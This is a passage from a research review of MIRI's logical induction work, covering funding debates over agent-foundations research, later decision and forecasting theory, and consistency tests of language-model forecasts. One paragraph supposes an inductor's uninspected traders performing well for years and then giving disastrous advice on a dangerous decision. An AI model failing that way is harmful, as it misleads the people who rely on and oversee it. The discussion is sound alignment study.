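HRAD had few advocates among AI researchers, which also counted against it. MIRI's awkward relationship with academia could explain some of this. Dewey believed, for example, that MIRI had made a very significant advance in philosophical decision theory, although few philosophers had taken it up. But a few philosophers who had studied that work seriously had persuaded him of its importance. No comparable group had persuaded him of HRAD's value as AI research, and the foundation's technical advisers, whom he trusted most, were unconvinced.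 He did not know how many strong advocates it would take to change his mind. The foundation reported one strong advocate later that year, when it explained its larger grant to MIRI.

### Twenty per cent, then ten

Dewey considered a case in which HRAD research reached a high level of maturity and people did relatively little other alignment research. He gave about a 20% chance that HRAD would then significantly help researchers build aligned systems around the time advanced AI first became possible. His estimate fell to about 10% once he allowed for the other research people were likely to do, and he thought this lower figure should guide funding.

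He had heard MIRI present logical induction during the 2016 review, so he presumably took it into account in both figures. His respect for MIRI's staff also raised them. He thought it would be wrong to give as little as a 1% chance that their views were closer to the truth than his own.

A 10% chance of helping is a lot if the alternative is a global catastrophe. One commenter, whose own estimate was higher, wrote that even at 10% he would want as many people working on HRAD as were available. But Dewey's figure assumes that the research matures, and logical induction left most of the HRAD agenda unsolved. If a donor thinks there is a 10% chance that the rest will be solved in time, the chance that HRAD both matures and helps is only 1%. The value of a donation then depends on how much of that 1% it accounts for.

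Dewey favoured funding some HRAD work because other researchers and funders were likely to neglect it, and because MIRI could use more money straight away, whereas most technical safety projects also needed a lot of the foundation's staff time. But he expected most of the value of the foundation's grants to come from drawing more people into the field, and HRAD attracted few. He thought MIRI was about the right size to keep testing the idea, and was ambivalent about funding its growth.

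### Better precedents than AIXI

Soares replied in the comments that Dewey's summary was decent but overstated the danger of minor mistakes. He was concerned about early decisions that look small but later make a system extremely hard to align. He did not expect every small flaw to cause a catastrophe, or think that an advanced AI's code had to be free of bugs. He compared such early decisions to one made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programs that mishandle the marker can read or overwrite other parts of memory, and the choice was still causing security holes decades later.

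Soares also largely accepted the point about AIXI, but thought AIXI was the wrong precedent. It had little influence, he said, because it combined ideas that AI researchers already used, such as preferring simple hypotheses and searching through possible plans. He preferred the examples of Claude Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine learning researchers use Bayesian reasoning to justify their methods, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to be useful in the same way.

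In his earlier reply to the foundation's reviewers, Soares gave a more mathematical reason to think so. Let f be the function that takes an AI system's next action and returns a number for how good the universe will be if the system takes it. The system has to find an action that makes f large, but it lacks the time to compute f exactly, so it has to make good guesses about f's outputs. In this sense the whole problem of AI is a problem of logical uncertainty, plus the decision theory problem of defining "if the system takes it".

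This makes it plausible that logical uncertainty matters for advanced AI, but it does not show that a theory of it would favour safety, because a dangerous system also needs to make f large, with a different idea of "good". The examples of Bayes and Shannon are further weakened because Soares picked them knowing that they had succeeded. Dewey's search for precedents started from the theories most similar to HRAD, and those had helped much less.

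A commenter suggested temporal logic, which is used in software engineering, as a precedent. When several processes use the same data at once, they can overwrite each other's work or wait for each other forever. Temporal logic lets engineers state exact requirements, such as "a process that requests a resource will eventually get it", and check a design against them. It is useful even though it leaves out most of what a program does. HRAD might likewise supply exact requirements for part of an AI system. Dewey called the comparison interesting.

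The logical induction criterion would be hard to use as a test of a system's behavior. It permits any finite run of bad probabilities, so nothing a system has done so far could show that the system violates it. An engineer would need a version that specifies how many mistakes a system may make and when it must stop making them.

As a more direct test, Dewey wondered whether HRAD could help explain failures in systems like AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. AlphaGo faces something like logical uncertainty, because the rules determine the outcome of every line of play but the program can examine only a few. Success would have given Dewey the precedent he was missing.

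### Was the rival approach really better?

Dewey halved his estimate from 20% to 10% because he was about 75% confident that another line of research looked more promising. He called it "learning to reason from humans" and based it largely on Paul Christiano's work. The aim is to train a system to reason in ways that match human examples or win human approval. If people endorse every step of the system's reasoning, a very harmful decision would have to come from a series of steps that all looked acceptable. The system would also check with people when it was unsure.

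Christiano thought such a system would need only a rough understanding of people. With even a vague idea of what users want, it could infer that they would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right behaviour as surrounded by a huge crater of "good enough" behaviours, such as asking the user and not manipulating them, so designers only had to land somewhere in the crater.

Dewey admitted that his arguments for this approach were loose. He also said that making the approach reliable might require parts of HRAD, including logical uncertainty, though he thought this unlikely. If it did, a theory like logical induction could help an approach that otherwise competes with MIRI's.

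Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI risk, challenged the comparison. He suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because it was newer and fewer people had criticised it. He estimated that MIRI's approach had received at least ten times as much public discussion. He pointed out that Christiano had become more worried about some parts of his own plan during 2016. He also said the plan would have to solve the problem that a system forbidden to use certain dangerous techniques may be unable to compete with systems whose owners don't care.

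Dai also thought the foundation might have a blind spot. All four advisers in the 2016 review had a background in machine learning or favoured an approach to alignment based on it. But when the foundation made a grant to OpenAI, it did not seem to have consulted anyone likely to be similarly sceptical of OpenAI, and two of the advisers worked at OpenAI. One reply was that Christiano knew MIRI's work better than almost anyone outside it and had at first pursued its approach himself. Dai responded by listing other people who knew the work well.

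Dewey accepted that the point about scrutiny had some merit. But he had found Christiano's reasons for considering his approach promising much easier to understand than MIRI's case beyond the simple version, although MIRI had been making its case for longer. Dai thought that less scrutiny might explain this too, since an approach is easier to explain before it has had to answer many objections. The exchange gives a donor good reason to be less sure of the drop from 20% to 10%, but it does not affect the 20%, which Dewey reached before making the comparison.

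### Reliable in the long run

Christiano agreed that his approach had received less criticism. He replied that it was also more concrete, since he was already writing code that people could criticise, and that MIRI's approach would have many of the same problems. As a first example, he said that logical inductors and Solomonoff's method have reliability problems like those of machine learning.

A trained neural network can do well on every example its makers try and then fail badly on a new kind of input. Its makers often can't predict the failure because they don't understand how the network reaches its answers. A logical inductor has the same weakness. It gives influence to traders that have made money, and those traders are arbitrary programs that nobody has inspected. A trader could predict well for a million days and then be wrong on the day the inductor is used to advise on something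 dangerous. The trader would lose money and the prices would improve afterwards, and the inductor would still meet its criterion despite having given disastrous advice.

According to Christiano, the most promising remedies apply to both cases. Researchers could learn to look inside the hypotheses, work out which kinds tend to fail catastrophically, search deliberately for inputs that cause failures, or act only when many different predictors agree. He saw this overlap partly as good news for MIRI, because it might connect MIRI's work to mainstream machine learning. But he also thought it was a reason to concentrate on the difficulties the two approaches share, rather than on topics such as decision theory and logical uncertainty.

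Dai instead thought that if Solomonoff's method has such problems, it is probably the wrong ideal, and theorists should look for a better one before anybody tries to patch it. Logical induction improves on Solomonoff's method by being able to reason about mathematics. But its guarantees do not remove this danger, so the theorem gives no direct reason to trust a system built on logical induction.

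### Four ways the research might help

MIRI's supporters have sometimes disagreed about how HRAD would make AI safer. *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) distinguishes four arguments that people had tended to conflate.

- **Incidental utility:** the research produces something of value for safety, whether or not other research is more important.
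- **Deconfusion:** nobody can align advanced AI without a clearer understanding of minds and agency, even if that understanding never becomes an exact theory.
- **Precise specification:** researchers can find a theory exact enough to let them build at least one advanced system that they understand.
- **Prediction:** researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any advanced system will do, including one that somebody else built by opaque methods.

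Logical induction fits the first two most easily. It helps less with specification, because it has no account of goals or of choosing between actions. For prediction, the theorems apply only to systems that meet the logical induction criterion, and a trained neural network need not meet it. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who had used prediction to justify the research, although critics sometimes seemed to assume that prediction was the goal. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, did defend that goal.

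All the arguments except incidental utility are for making HRAD the top priority. Rice and Manheim say this requires that AI safety matters and that safety research based on machine learning is unlikely to succeed. It also requires at least one of the following: an inexact theory is enough to help, an exact theory exists and people can use it to align AI, or an exact theory can predict arbitrary systems. Logical induction is mainly evidence that an exact theory of good reasoning exists, which is one part of one of these conditions.

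Even that is open to dispute. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that MIRI's theories would always be too imprecise to build on. Rice and Manheim define a precise theory as one that supports at least two further levels of theory or engineering, so a theorem can be rigorous without being precise in this sense. In their example from economics, a fully successful theory would lead from individual preferences to markets, and from markets to inflation and recessions.

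Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are messy. Logical induction is some evidence against this, because a single short criterion turned out to imply calibration, self-trust and many other properties. But logical induction describes prediction with no limit on computing time, and the messiness may come from having to think quickly.

Rice and Manheim also recorded the objection that HRAD could do harm by helping people build powerful AI sooner. Dai gave this as a reason he stopped working on decision theory. Rice and Manheim did not try to settle the debate, but they found wide agreement that the field should pursue several approaches at once. That agreement is an argument for giving HRAD some money, but it doesn't settle how much.

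### A co-author's ratings

In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, published in November 2020, Critch gave each of ten research areas a score out of ten for how much it helps with existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. He called the scores entirely subjective.

| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 |
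|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 7 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar inputs | 1 | 4 | 3 |

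Agent foundations came seventh for helpfulness but first for educational value and neglect. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area happened at MIRI. He thought agent foundations did more than any other area to question faulty assumptions about how to make AI safe.

He also explained why small gaps in understanding could matter. If people perform an operation with AI a million times and want to be just 55% sure that none of them leads to disaster, they need to be about 99.99994% sure that each one is safe. Understanding AI that well seems to require good foundations.

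He gave the research a low score for helpfulness because it could be misused. A theory that helps people understand agents could also help an advertiser manipulate the public, or help someone build a powerful decision-making system with bad goals. So an arbitrary contribution to the subject might do no good, while work aimed at real ethical problems could be extremely helpful. He recommended applying the theory to areas such as fairness and interpretability, the study of how trained AI systems work inside.

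Critch had good reason to think well of logical induction, so his score of 3 deserves some weight. However, his scale measured something different from Dewey's. He gave only 1 to preference learning, which overlaps with the approach Dewey favoured, partly because companies would work on it anyway.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, defended the programme as a distinct kind of work, neither quite mathematics nor quite science. Its researchers want to understand something in the real world, but they work almost entirely by looking for the right definitions and proving theorems. Altair could not think of an experiment that would help, because powerful agents don't exist yet and building one to study would be too dangerous. He compared the work to Turing's theory of computation, which he thought people in Charles Babbage's time could have developed without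 inventing the transistor, if they had seen the need.

A comment on the essay objected that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that later proved useful and forget the great majority that never did. The commenter thought computation might be unusual in having a neat theory, and asked why a theory of agency should apply to the first dangerous system if it doesn't apply to humans or current AI models, which can already be studied.

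Another reader answered that most experiments also produce nothing useful, and that thinking from first principles had produced a large share of scientific progress, including information theory and much of Einstein's work. The critic replied that scientists can use experiments to decide which theories to reject. The theorem behind logical induction has been proved. Working through a proof can expose an error in the theorem, but not a mistaken belief that AI systems resemble what the theorem describes.

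MIRI acknowledged a similar difficulty in 2018, when it wrote that outsiders would have to recognise deconfusion "mostly via abstract arguments". It also intended to pass its understanding on to the people who would build advanced AI. This plan works only if those people want the results and receive them before they finish. MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, and it later parted with the agent foundations team mainly over timing. A donor can agree with MIRI about the value of clear theory and still conclude that the theory will come too late.

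The dispute over MIRI's early funding continued in the comments on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment. Dai argued that more money for MIRI in 2016 would have paid for a small team to try to build a self-improving AI. He based this on a plan from around 2013 that he had never seen MIRI clearly withdraw, and on what a former MIRI researcher had told him. The retrospective's author asked for a source and replied that even such a plan began with solving agent foundations, so a team that got stuck there would not have built anything dangerous.

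Some funding for related work remains. *Understanding Trust* (2026) is a progress report that a researcher wrote at the request of Manifund, a funding platform, on work done with a grant in 2025. The researcher had also written up some ideas closer to machine learning and found somebody interested in testing them experimentally.

A former MIRI research associate who was one of the programme's earliest contributors also joined the discussion of the retrospective. He had come up with the main idea behind a paper on cooperation between programs, and he still loved the subject. But he did not think agent foundations had much connection to aligning the AI systems companies are now developing. He called it "only" an extremely fun field of mathematics and philosophy, and left it to others to decide whether it deserved funding.

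## What theory has been built on it?

Most of the theory built directly on logical induction addresses how to choose between actions and how to forecast a world that is only partly predictable, two questions the 2016 paper left open. Five people wrote the three main works, and three of the five were affiliated with MIRI. A larger body of theory shares the aims of logical induction but uses different mathematics, and it includes nearly all the relevant work from 2025 and 2026.

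### Early notes on the definition

In autumn 2016, MIRI's researchers and their associates posted short notes on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum. A November newsletter on the Future of Life Institute's website lists one called "Logical Inductor Limits Are Dense Under Pointwise Convergence". Roughly, for any consistent set of probabilities, any finite list of sentences and any margin of error, some logical inductor's prices for those sentences will end up within that margin of your chosen probabilities. The criterion therefore does little to constrain what anyone should believe about a particular statement that the axioms can neither prove nor disprove.

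Other notes covered universal inductors, algorithms that meet the criterion whatever the deductive process publishes. The 2016 algorithm is universal. Requiring universality rules out an algorithm made for a single deductive process, which could have the answers built in. It also makes the exact wording of the criterion matter less. One weaker version permits prices that never change, but any algorithm that meets it for every deductive process appears to meet the original too.

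### The action nobody takes

MIRI's researchers also tried to build a decision-maker on top of a logical inductor. The obvious design estimates how much it would gain from each action and takes the action with the highest estimate. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) showed that this design can fail at a very easy choice. Every day, an agent that cares only about money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It should learn to take the $10 bill, but with some logical inductors it doesn't.

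The trouble comes from bets about what would happen if the agent took the $10. A trader can make such a bet by selling shares in "the agent takes the $10 and gains $10" and buying a smaller number in "the agent takes the $10". If the agent takes the $5, both sentences are false and nobody owes anything. If rich traders bet that the $10 bill would turn out to be worthless, the agent believes the resulting prices and takes the $5. Those traders therefore cannot lose money, better-informed traders cannot win it from them, and the market still meets the criterion.

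*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a similar trap for an agent that uses proofs instead of prices. The agent searches for a proof that one bill would bring more money than the other. Löb's theorem states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. Let P be the claim that if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing. If the agent found a proof of P, it would take the $5. "The agent takes the $10" would then be false, and P would be true because a false statement implies anything. By Löb's theorem a proof of P exists, so an agent that searches long enough may find it and take the $5.

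One remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict. The bets are then settled, and someone loses money on the false prices. But a surprising action can have a different result from a habitual one. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, someone applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer would reject an applicant with a settled policy of stealing, but could not foresee a rare, random theft, which might therefore go unpunished. An agent that learned about theft only from its random experiments would underestimate the risk of adopting such a policy.

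A reader of Garrabrant's post pointed out that earlier idealised agents, which could settle any mathematical question, did not need forced experiments. The reader concluded that the first obstacle might come from approximating such an agent rather than from the ideal itself.

The second obstacle is about commitments. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate the general issue with a card game. Alice draws a high or low card and may show it to Bob, who then states his probability p that it is high. Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows every low card, she loses nothing on those, but Bob infers that any hidden card is high, so she loses $1 on each high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she never shows a card, Bob says 50% and she always loses 25 cents. So Alice does better on average if she follows the plan she would have chosen before looking, even when she is holding a low card.

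Wei Dai's updateless decision theory tells an agent to follow the policy its earlier self would have chosen. This works if the earlier self could foresee every situation. But when the hidden fact is mathematical, the earlier self is a logical inductor on an earlier day, when it had done less computation and its probabilities were less reliable. Nobody has a satisfactory account of how far a reasoner should defer to a less competent version of itself.

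### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the first obstacle by judging an agent only by the rewards it receives, not by the value of actions it didn't take. They considered choosing actions by a logical inductor's expected utilities, but rejected this because of the obstacle. Randomising would have helped, but they did not want a theory of rational choice to require it. They kept the idea of a contest among all efficiently computable strategies.

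In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended action and a promised reward between 0 and 1 in each round. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its reward estimates must not exceed the rewards it gets, on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis's promised rewards keep exceeding the agent's estimates, the agent must keep testing that hypothesis. It may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if the total amount by which rewards fall short of the promises in those tests grows without limit.

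An auction meets both conditions. Suppose that in every round the agent can take either 60 cents or a ticket that pays a dollar if a remote binary digit of pi is 1, and that nobody can predict the digits. The first hypothesis recommends the 60 cents and promises 60 cents, while the second recommends the ticket and promises 90 cents. Each starts with a dollar and bids what it promises, or all its money if it has less.

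In the first round the second hypothesis wins with a bid of 90 cents, so the agent takes the ticket. The winner pays its bid and collects the reward. If the digit is 0, the second hypothesis is left with 10 cents. It can then bid only 10 cents in the second round, so the first hypothesis wins, pays 60 cents and gets 60 cents back. If the digit is 1, the second hypothesis wins again, but bidding 90 cents loses it 40 cents a round on average, so it soon runs short of money.

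Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, so that a run of bad luck cannot exclude it forever. For example, hypothesis number i might get 1/(n × i²) dollars in round n. The total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit. The second hypothesis gets from 10 cents back to 60 only when the round number is about seven times as large. The agent therefore never stops testing the ticket, but the tests become so rare that they hardly affect its average reward.

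The same rule solves the problem of the two bills. If the agent expects $5, a hypothesis that recommends the $10 and promises $10 is promising more than the agent expects, so the agent has to test it. The agent finds that it does get the $10, and must eventually accept the hypothesis.

These agents also need little computation by the standards of this field. An agent that considers every hypothesis that runs within some time limit needs only slightly more time than that limit. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that two of these agents can learn to cooperate in a one-off prisoner's dilemma, though the theorem allows many other outcomes and does not determine which one a given pair will reach.

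Like logical induction, the theory has guarantees that hold only in the long run, and it cannot be used to work out what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture. The agents also care only about the current round's reward. Their estimates need not obey the laws of probability even in the limit, and Oesterheld and colleagues left open whether a stronger criterion could ensure that they do. They suspect that logical inductors with some randomness added could be used to build such agents, but they did not prove it.

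Demski was at MIRI, while Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, so the paper is the clearest case of researchers outside MIRI helping to develop the idea. It appeared at the conference that had accepted the short version of "Logical Induction" six years earlier.

### Changing your mind without Bayes' theorem

*Embedded Agency*, by two MIRI researchers, is mainly a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, and so are smaller than it. A Bayesian reasoner starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some out as evidence arrives. An embedded agent cannot hold even one complete description of its world, so the real one is probably not on its list.

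Reasoning can go badly wrong when the truth is not among the hypotheses considered. Suppose a coin is fair, but you consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads a third of the time and that it lands heads two thirds of the time, and you start with equal confidence in each. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis and each tail halves them. When heads are 20 ahead, the odds favour the second hypothesis by about a million to one, and when tails are 20 ahead, they favour the first by as much. With a fair coin, both will happen again and again. Demski and Garrabrant list such endless swings, along with poor calibration, among the possible results of leaving out the truth.

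Logical inductors avoid this failure because their prices converge even if no trader has a correct account of everything. Their prices also change in a way that Bayes' theorem does not describe, since a price can move without any new facts, just because the traders had another day to compute.

Demski developed this point in later essays, drawing on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Jeffrey argued that a rational person can change their mind without becoming certain of any new statement. For example, if you glimpse a cloth by candlelight, you may become fairly confident that it is green without being able to name anything you learned for certain. Demski treats logical inductors as a worked example of such a reasoner. They don't strictly follow Bayes' rule, but they still resist exploitation and come to trust their future beliefs. The essays interpret the 2016 theorems but do not extend them.

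### Forecasting half a pattern

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, applied the market to ordinary forecasting instead of logic. Suppose the second bit of every pair in a stream repeats the first, while the first bits follow no pattern you could hope to find. A good forecaster should still learn to predict the second bits. The usual guarantees don't ensure this, because they either assume that some hypothesis describes the whole stream or show only that the forecaster will do about as well as the best complete hypothesis.

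Vanessa Kosoy, who gave a MIRI email address, defined an incomplete model as a set of probability distributions that share some feature. Here the set contains every distribution in which second bits repeat first bits. For each incomplete model, she constructed gamblers that profit if the model is right and the forecasts disagree with it. If the forecaster gives a repeat only a 70% chance, a gambler can pay 70 cents for a ticket that always pays a dollar, so a forecaster that no gambler can beat must move towards 100%. As in logical induction, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are forecasts at which the gamblers together make no net profit.

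Kosoy proved that for any finite or infinite list of incomplete models, some forecaster will, with probability 1, learn every true model on the list. An incomplete model can also be vaguer than a rule about certain bits. It might require only that each of a sensor's three possible readings has at least a 10% chance, which is the case if the sensor gives a random reading 30% of the time.

She described her method as a generalisation of logical induction. It covers random observations, which the original did not, and does not need logical sentences. She deliberately set computing time aside, so the theorem shows that a forecaster exists but gives no practical way to run one. It also sets no limit on how long learning takes.

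Damini Kusum's *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) obtained similar results without traders. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. When a definite answer would create a contradiction, it answers at random. Cole Wyeth and colleagues had already used a reflective oracle to construct a version of Solomonoff's method that competes with every hypothesis a program could compute using the oracle. Kusum asked whether their predictor also learns partial patterns.

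Her argument compares this predictor with a copy that differs only in always predicting a repeat on the second bits. The copy is one of the hypotheses the predictor competes with, so the predictor's total disadvantage has a fixed limit, which depends on the length of the program needed to describe the change. If that program and a fixed overhead come to 100 bits, the predictor can give a true repeat a probability of 80% or less at most 310 times. Kosoy's theorem doesn't include such a number. No computer can run the predictor, because the oracle's answers can't be computed exactly.

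### Estimates from arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, has also studied how to reason about mathematics without proof. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) proposed looking for a "heuristic estimator", a program that would take a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess based on those arguments.

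The main example is the twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. Like the argument about Fermat primes, the argument for it assumes that a number near N has about a 1/ln N chance of being prime. If you know of no connection between x being prime and x + 2 being prime, you can multiply the two probabilities and expect about N/(ln N)² twin primes up to N, a number that grows without limit. New information can correct this kind of guess. For example, the same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 that are both prime, until someone points out that one of the two is always even.

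Christiano and colleagues wrote that methods for logical uncertainty, including logical induction, "would not automatically recognize intuitively valid heuristic arguments" of this kind. A logical inductor would not raise its probability for the twin prime conjecture when it first encountered the argument, although it would eventually learn to rely on such arguments if they kept predicting well. They thought methods for logical uncertainty might help set standards for an estimator but could not serve as one.

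A logical inductor reasons inductively, by giving more weight to algorithms that have done well so far. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) instead wanted an estimator to reason deductively from the arguments it is given, without relying on past success. For example, with no information about the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 to 120, the estimate of their sum should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the digit for √101 is 5 should raise the estimate to 90.5, and proofs of all twenty digits should bring it to the true value, 78.

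They also wanted an estimator to be unable to predict its own errors, which resembles the self-trust that logical inductors achieve in the limit. One version of this rule was too easy to satisfy, because an estimator could recognise questions about its own later estimates and repeat its current one. Another version required errors to average out over many similar problems. In one test case, satisfying this version with a simple type of formula was as hard as solving counting problems for which researchers believe no fast program exists. In another, a formula that satisfied it sometimes gave negative estimates for a quantity that had to be positive. They concluded that this version was unlikely to work.

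Christiano had worked with MIRI, and his estimators share a goal with logical induction but do not use its mathematics. Mathematicians can often see the force of a new argument before it has a track record, and the comparison shows that logical induction lacks this ability.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Most recent theory of embedded agents starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) try to state precisely and prove the common complaints about AIXI as a part of its own world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a theory of several learning agents that must predict one another. It uses a fixed-point argument to show that an oracle can correctly describe a predictor that depends on the oracle.

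Kusum's mentors included Wyeth, so these projects share people as well as a subject. None of these authors appears to have held a post at MIRI. But reflective oracles, the foundation for game theory that Owen Cotton-Barratt praised in 2016, came from earlier work by MIRI researchers and Christiano. Reflective oracles are less celebrated than the trader criterion but have so far been more useful in this area.

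In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) returned to the problem of assigning probabilities to all the sentences of arithmetic. They considered probabilities that give every arithmetical truth a value of 1 and meet Gaifman's condition on general claims. No formula of arithmetic can define such probabilities, because that formula would also define arithmetical truth, and Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do so. When they required certainty only about what the axioms can prove, they found probabilities that a formula can define but no program can compute.

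Their argument does not use logical induction, but a logical inductor's limiting prices are likewise definable and not computable.

The most straightforward recent use of the criterion is in *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey that invites mathematicians into the field. Levine discusses programs that read each other's source code, where each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. A program that has not yet found a proof may still need an estimate of how likely cooperation is, and he suggests using the price that a logical inductor assigns that day to "the opponent cooperates". He proves nothing new about this proposal, and the open problem he sets at the end of the discussion is about how long the proofs in Löb's theorem have to be.

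## Has it informed any practical AI system?

No AI system in everyday use is known to run logical induction or to approximate it. Its clearest influence on real AI is in a training experiment from September 2026, which penalised small language models whenever a simple trader could profit from their answers. Several other methods also use bets or markets, but their papers mostly credit older sources.

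A theory can influence a practical system in several ways, and four grades are worth separating:

- **Running it:** a system computes its probabilities with the 2016 algorithm.
- **Approximating it:** a system uses a faster method that someone designed to keep some of the algorithm's guarantees.
- **Borrowing the criterion:** researchers test or train a system by checking whether a limited trader can profit from its probabilities, and they credit logical induction for the idea.
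- **Resemblance:** a method uses bets, markets or rules of consistency, but its authors credit other sources.

An AI system can resemble logical induction without having borrowed from it, because Dutch books go back to the 1930s and prediction markets are also older than logical induction. Citations are the best public evidence of where researchers got an idea, but they are imperfect because researchers leave out work they know and cite work they barely used.

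### The algorithm as software

Anyone can download a working version of the algorithm from PyPI, the public library of Python software. *Logical induction in Python* describes the package, whose developer put simplicity ahead of efficiency. Unlike the full algorithm, which supplies its own traders, the package has the user supply a set of trading formulas at each step, along with a sentence to accept as true. It then looks for prices that those formulas cannot exploit.

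The package's example has two steps and a handful of sentences, such as "the sky is blue". After the first step, the program assigns probability 1 to "the sky is blue" and 0 to "the sky is blue or the sky is green", which breaks the laws of probability. This may not be a bug, because the logical induction criterion allows any number of mistakes early on. The package could help a programmer understand the construction, but nobody could use it to judge a conjecture.

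Nobody is known to have built a fast approximation either. The obvious obstacle is computing time. Another is that logical induction allows early mistakes, which makes it hard to tell whether an approximation has worked.

### Betting against a language model

Most of the practical work that resembles logical induction tests whether a language model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues (2024) wanted to judge forecasts about events years away without waiting for the outcomes. They treated a model's probabilities as prices and calculated how much profit a trader could guarantee at those prices, whatever happened.

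Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 70%, but gives the same event 40% when the question is worded differently. In their scheme, a trader who moves a price from p to q earns ln(q/p) dollars if the event happens and ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't. The arbitrageur moves both prices to 55.5%:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Moving 70% to 55.5% | −$0.232 | +$0.394 |
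| Moving 40% to 55.5% | +$0.327 | −$0.299 |
| Total | +$0.095 | +$0.095 |

The arbitrageur wins about 9.5 cents either way, and no other choice of prices guarantees more. Each trade moves the price, which keeps the profit finite. If the prices stayed fixed, the arbitrageur could repeat the trade and win any amount, so the profit would not measure how bad the inconsistency was.

Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to eight language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, testing some both with and without written reasoning. One check compares a claim with its negation. Another requires the probability of A times the probability of B given A to equal the probability of both. They took questions from two forecasting websites, generated others from news articles, and gave most of the forecasters 5,000 sets of related questions. A set failed if the arbitrageur could win at least one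 cent, which is roughly what happens when a model gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%.

OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the question sets from the forecasting websites. Forecasters that allowed larger arbitrage profits tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of 0.62 on the website questions and 0.49 on the news questions. The check on conditional probabilities had the highest correlation, 0.92 on the website questions. The negation check was unreliable, with a correlation of −0.36 on the news questions, where forecasters that contradicted themselves more tended to be slightly more accurate.

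They also tried to use the arbitrageur to improve forecasts. Their program asked a model several related questions and replaced its answers with the arbitrageur's prices. This made the model more consistent on the checks the program used, but did not reliably improve its consistency on other checks or its accuracy. They estimated that using all ten checks, with four rounds of correction, would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

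Paleka and colleagues credit the philosophical literature on Dutch books and the economist Robin Hanson's work on automated market makers, but they do not cite "Logical Induction". Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, who shared first authorship, knew the theory, having called it "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature" in a paper with Long Tran-Thanh that February. It may have shaped the project informally, but the published evidence shows only a resemblance. The test needs only a list of questions whose logical relations somebody already knows, and Bruno de Finetti's version of the Dutch book covers that case.

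Andrews and Sarkar (2026) also based their test in *Dutch Books for Language Models* on de Finetti's theorem, and they named the work of Paleka and colleagues as the closest to their own. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked how likely the next day's return was to fall in various ranges. They asked each question in a fresh session, as would happen if the questions came from different users.

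In one case, a model gave 40.00% to a small fall and 38.33% to a small rise, which add up to 78.33%, but it gave 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". An arbitrageur who buys a third of a share in each of the first two outcomes and sells a third of a share in the combined one gains about 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked against OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed much less in accuracy, though the more consistent ones were usually more accurate. Adding irrelevant details to the prompt could increase the profit tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster can be consistent without having good judgement. For example, an arbitrageur could make no guaranteed profit from a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

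*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes similar tests. One checks whether a model's probability for an event changes when the question describes the event differently. Another checks whether the model ever gives a broader event a lower probability than a narrower event within it.

All these tests examine a model at one moment, using relations the testers already know. The main advance of logical induction was learning such relations before they are proved, and none of the tests measures how well a model does this.

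### Looking for beliefs inside the network

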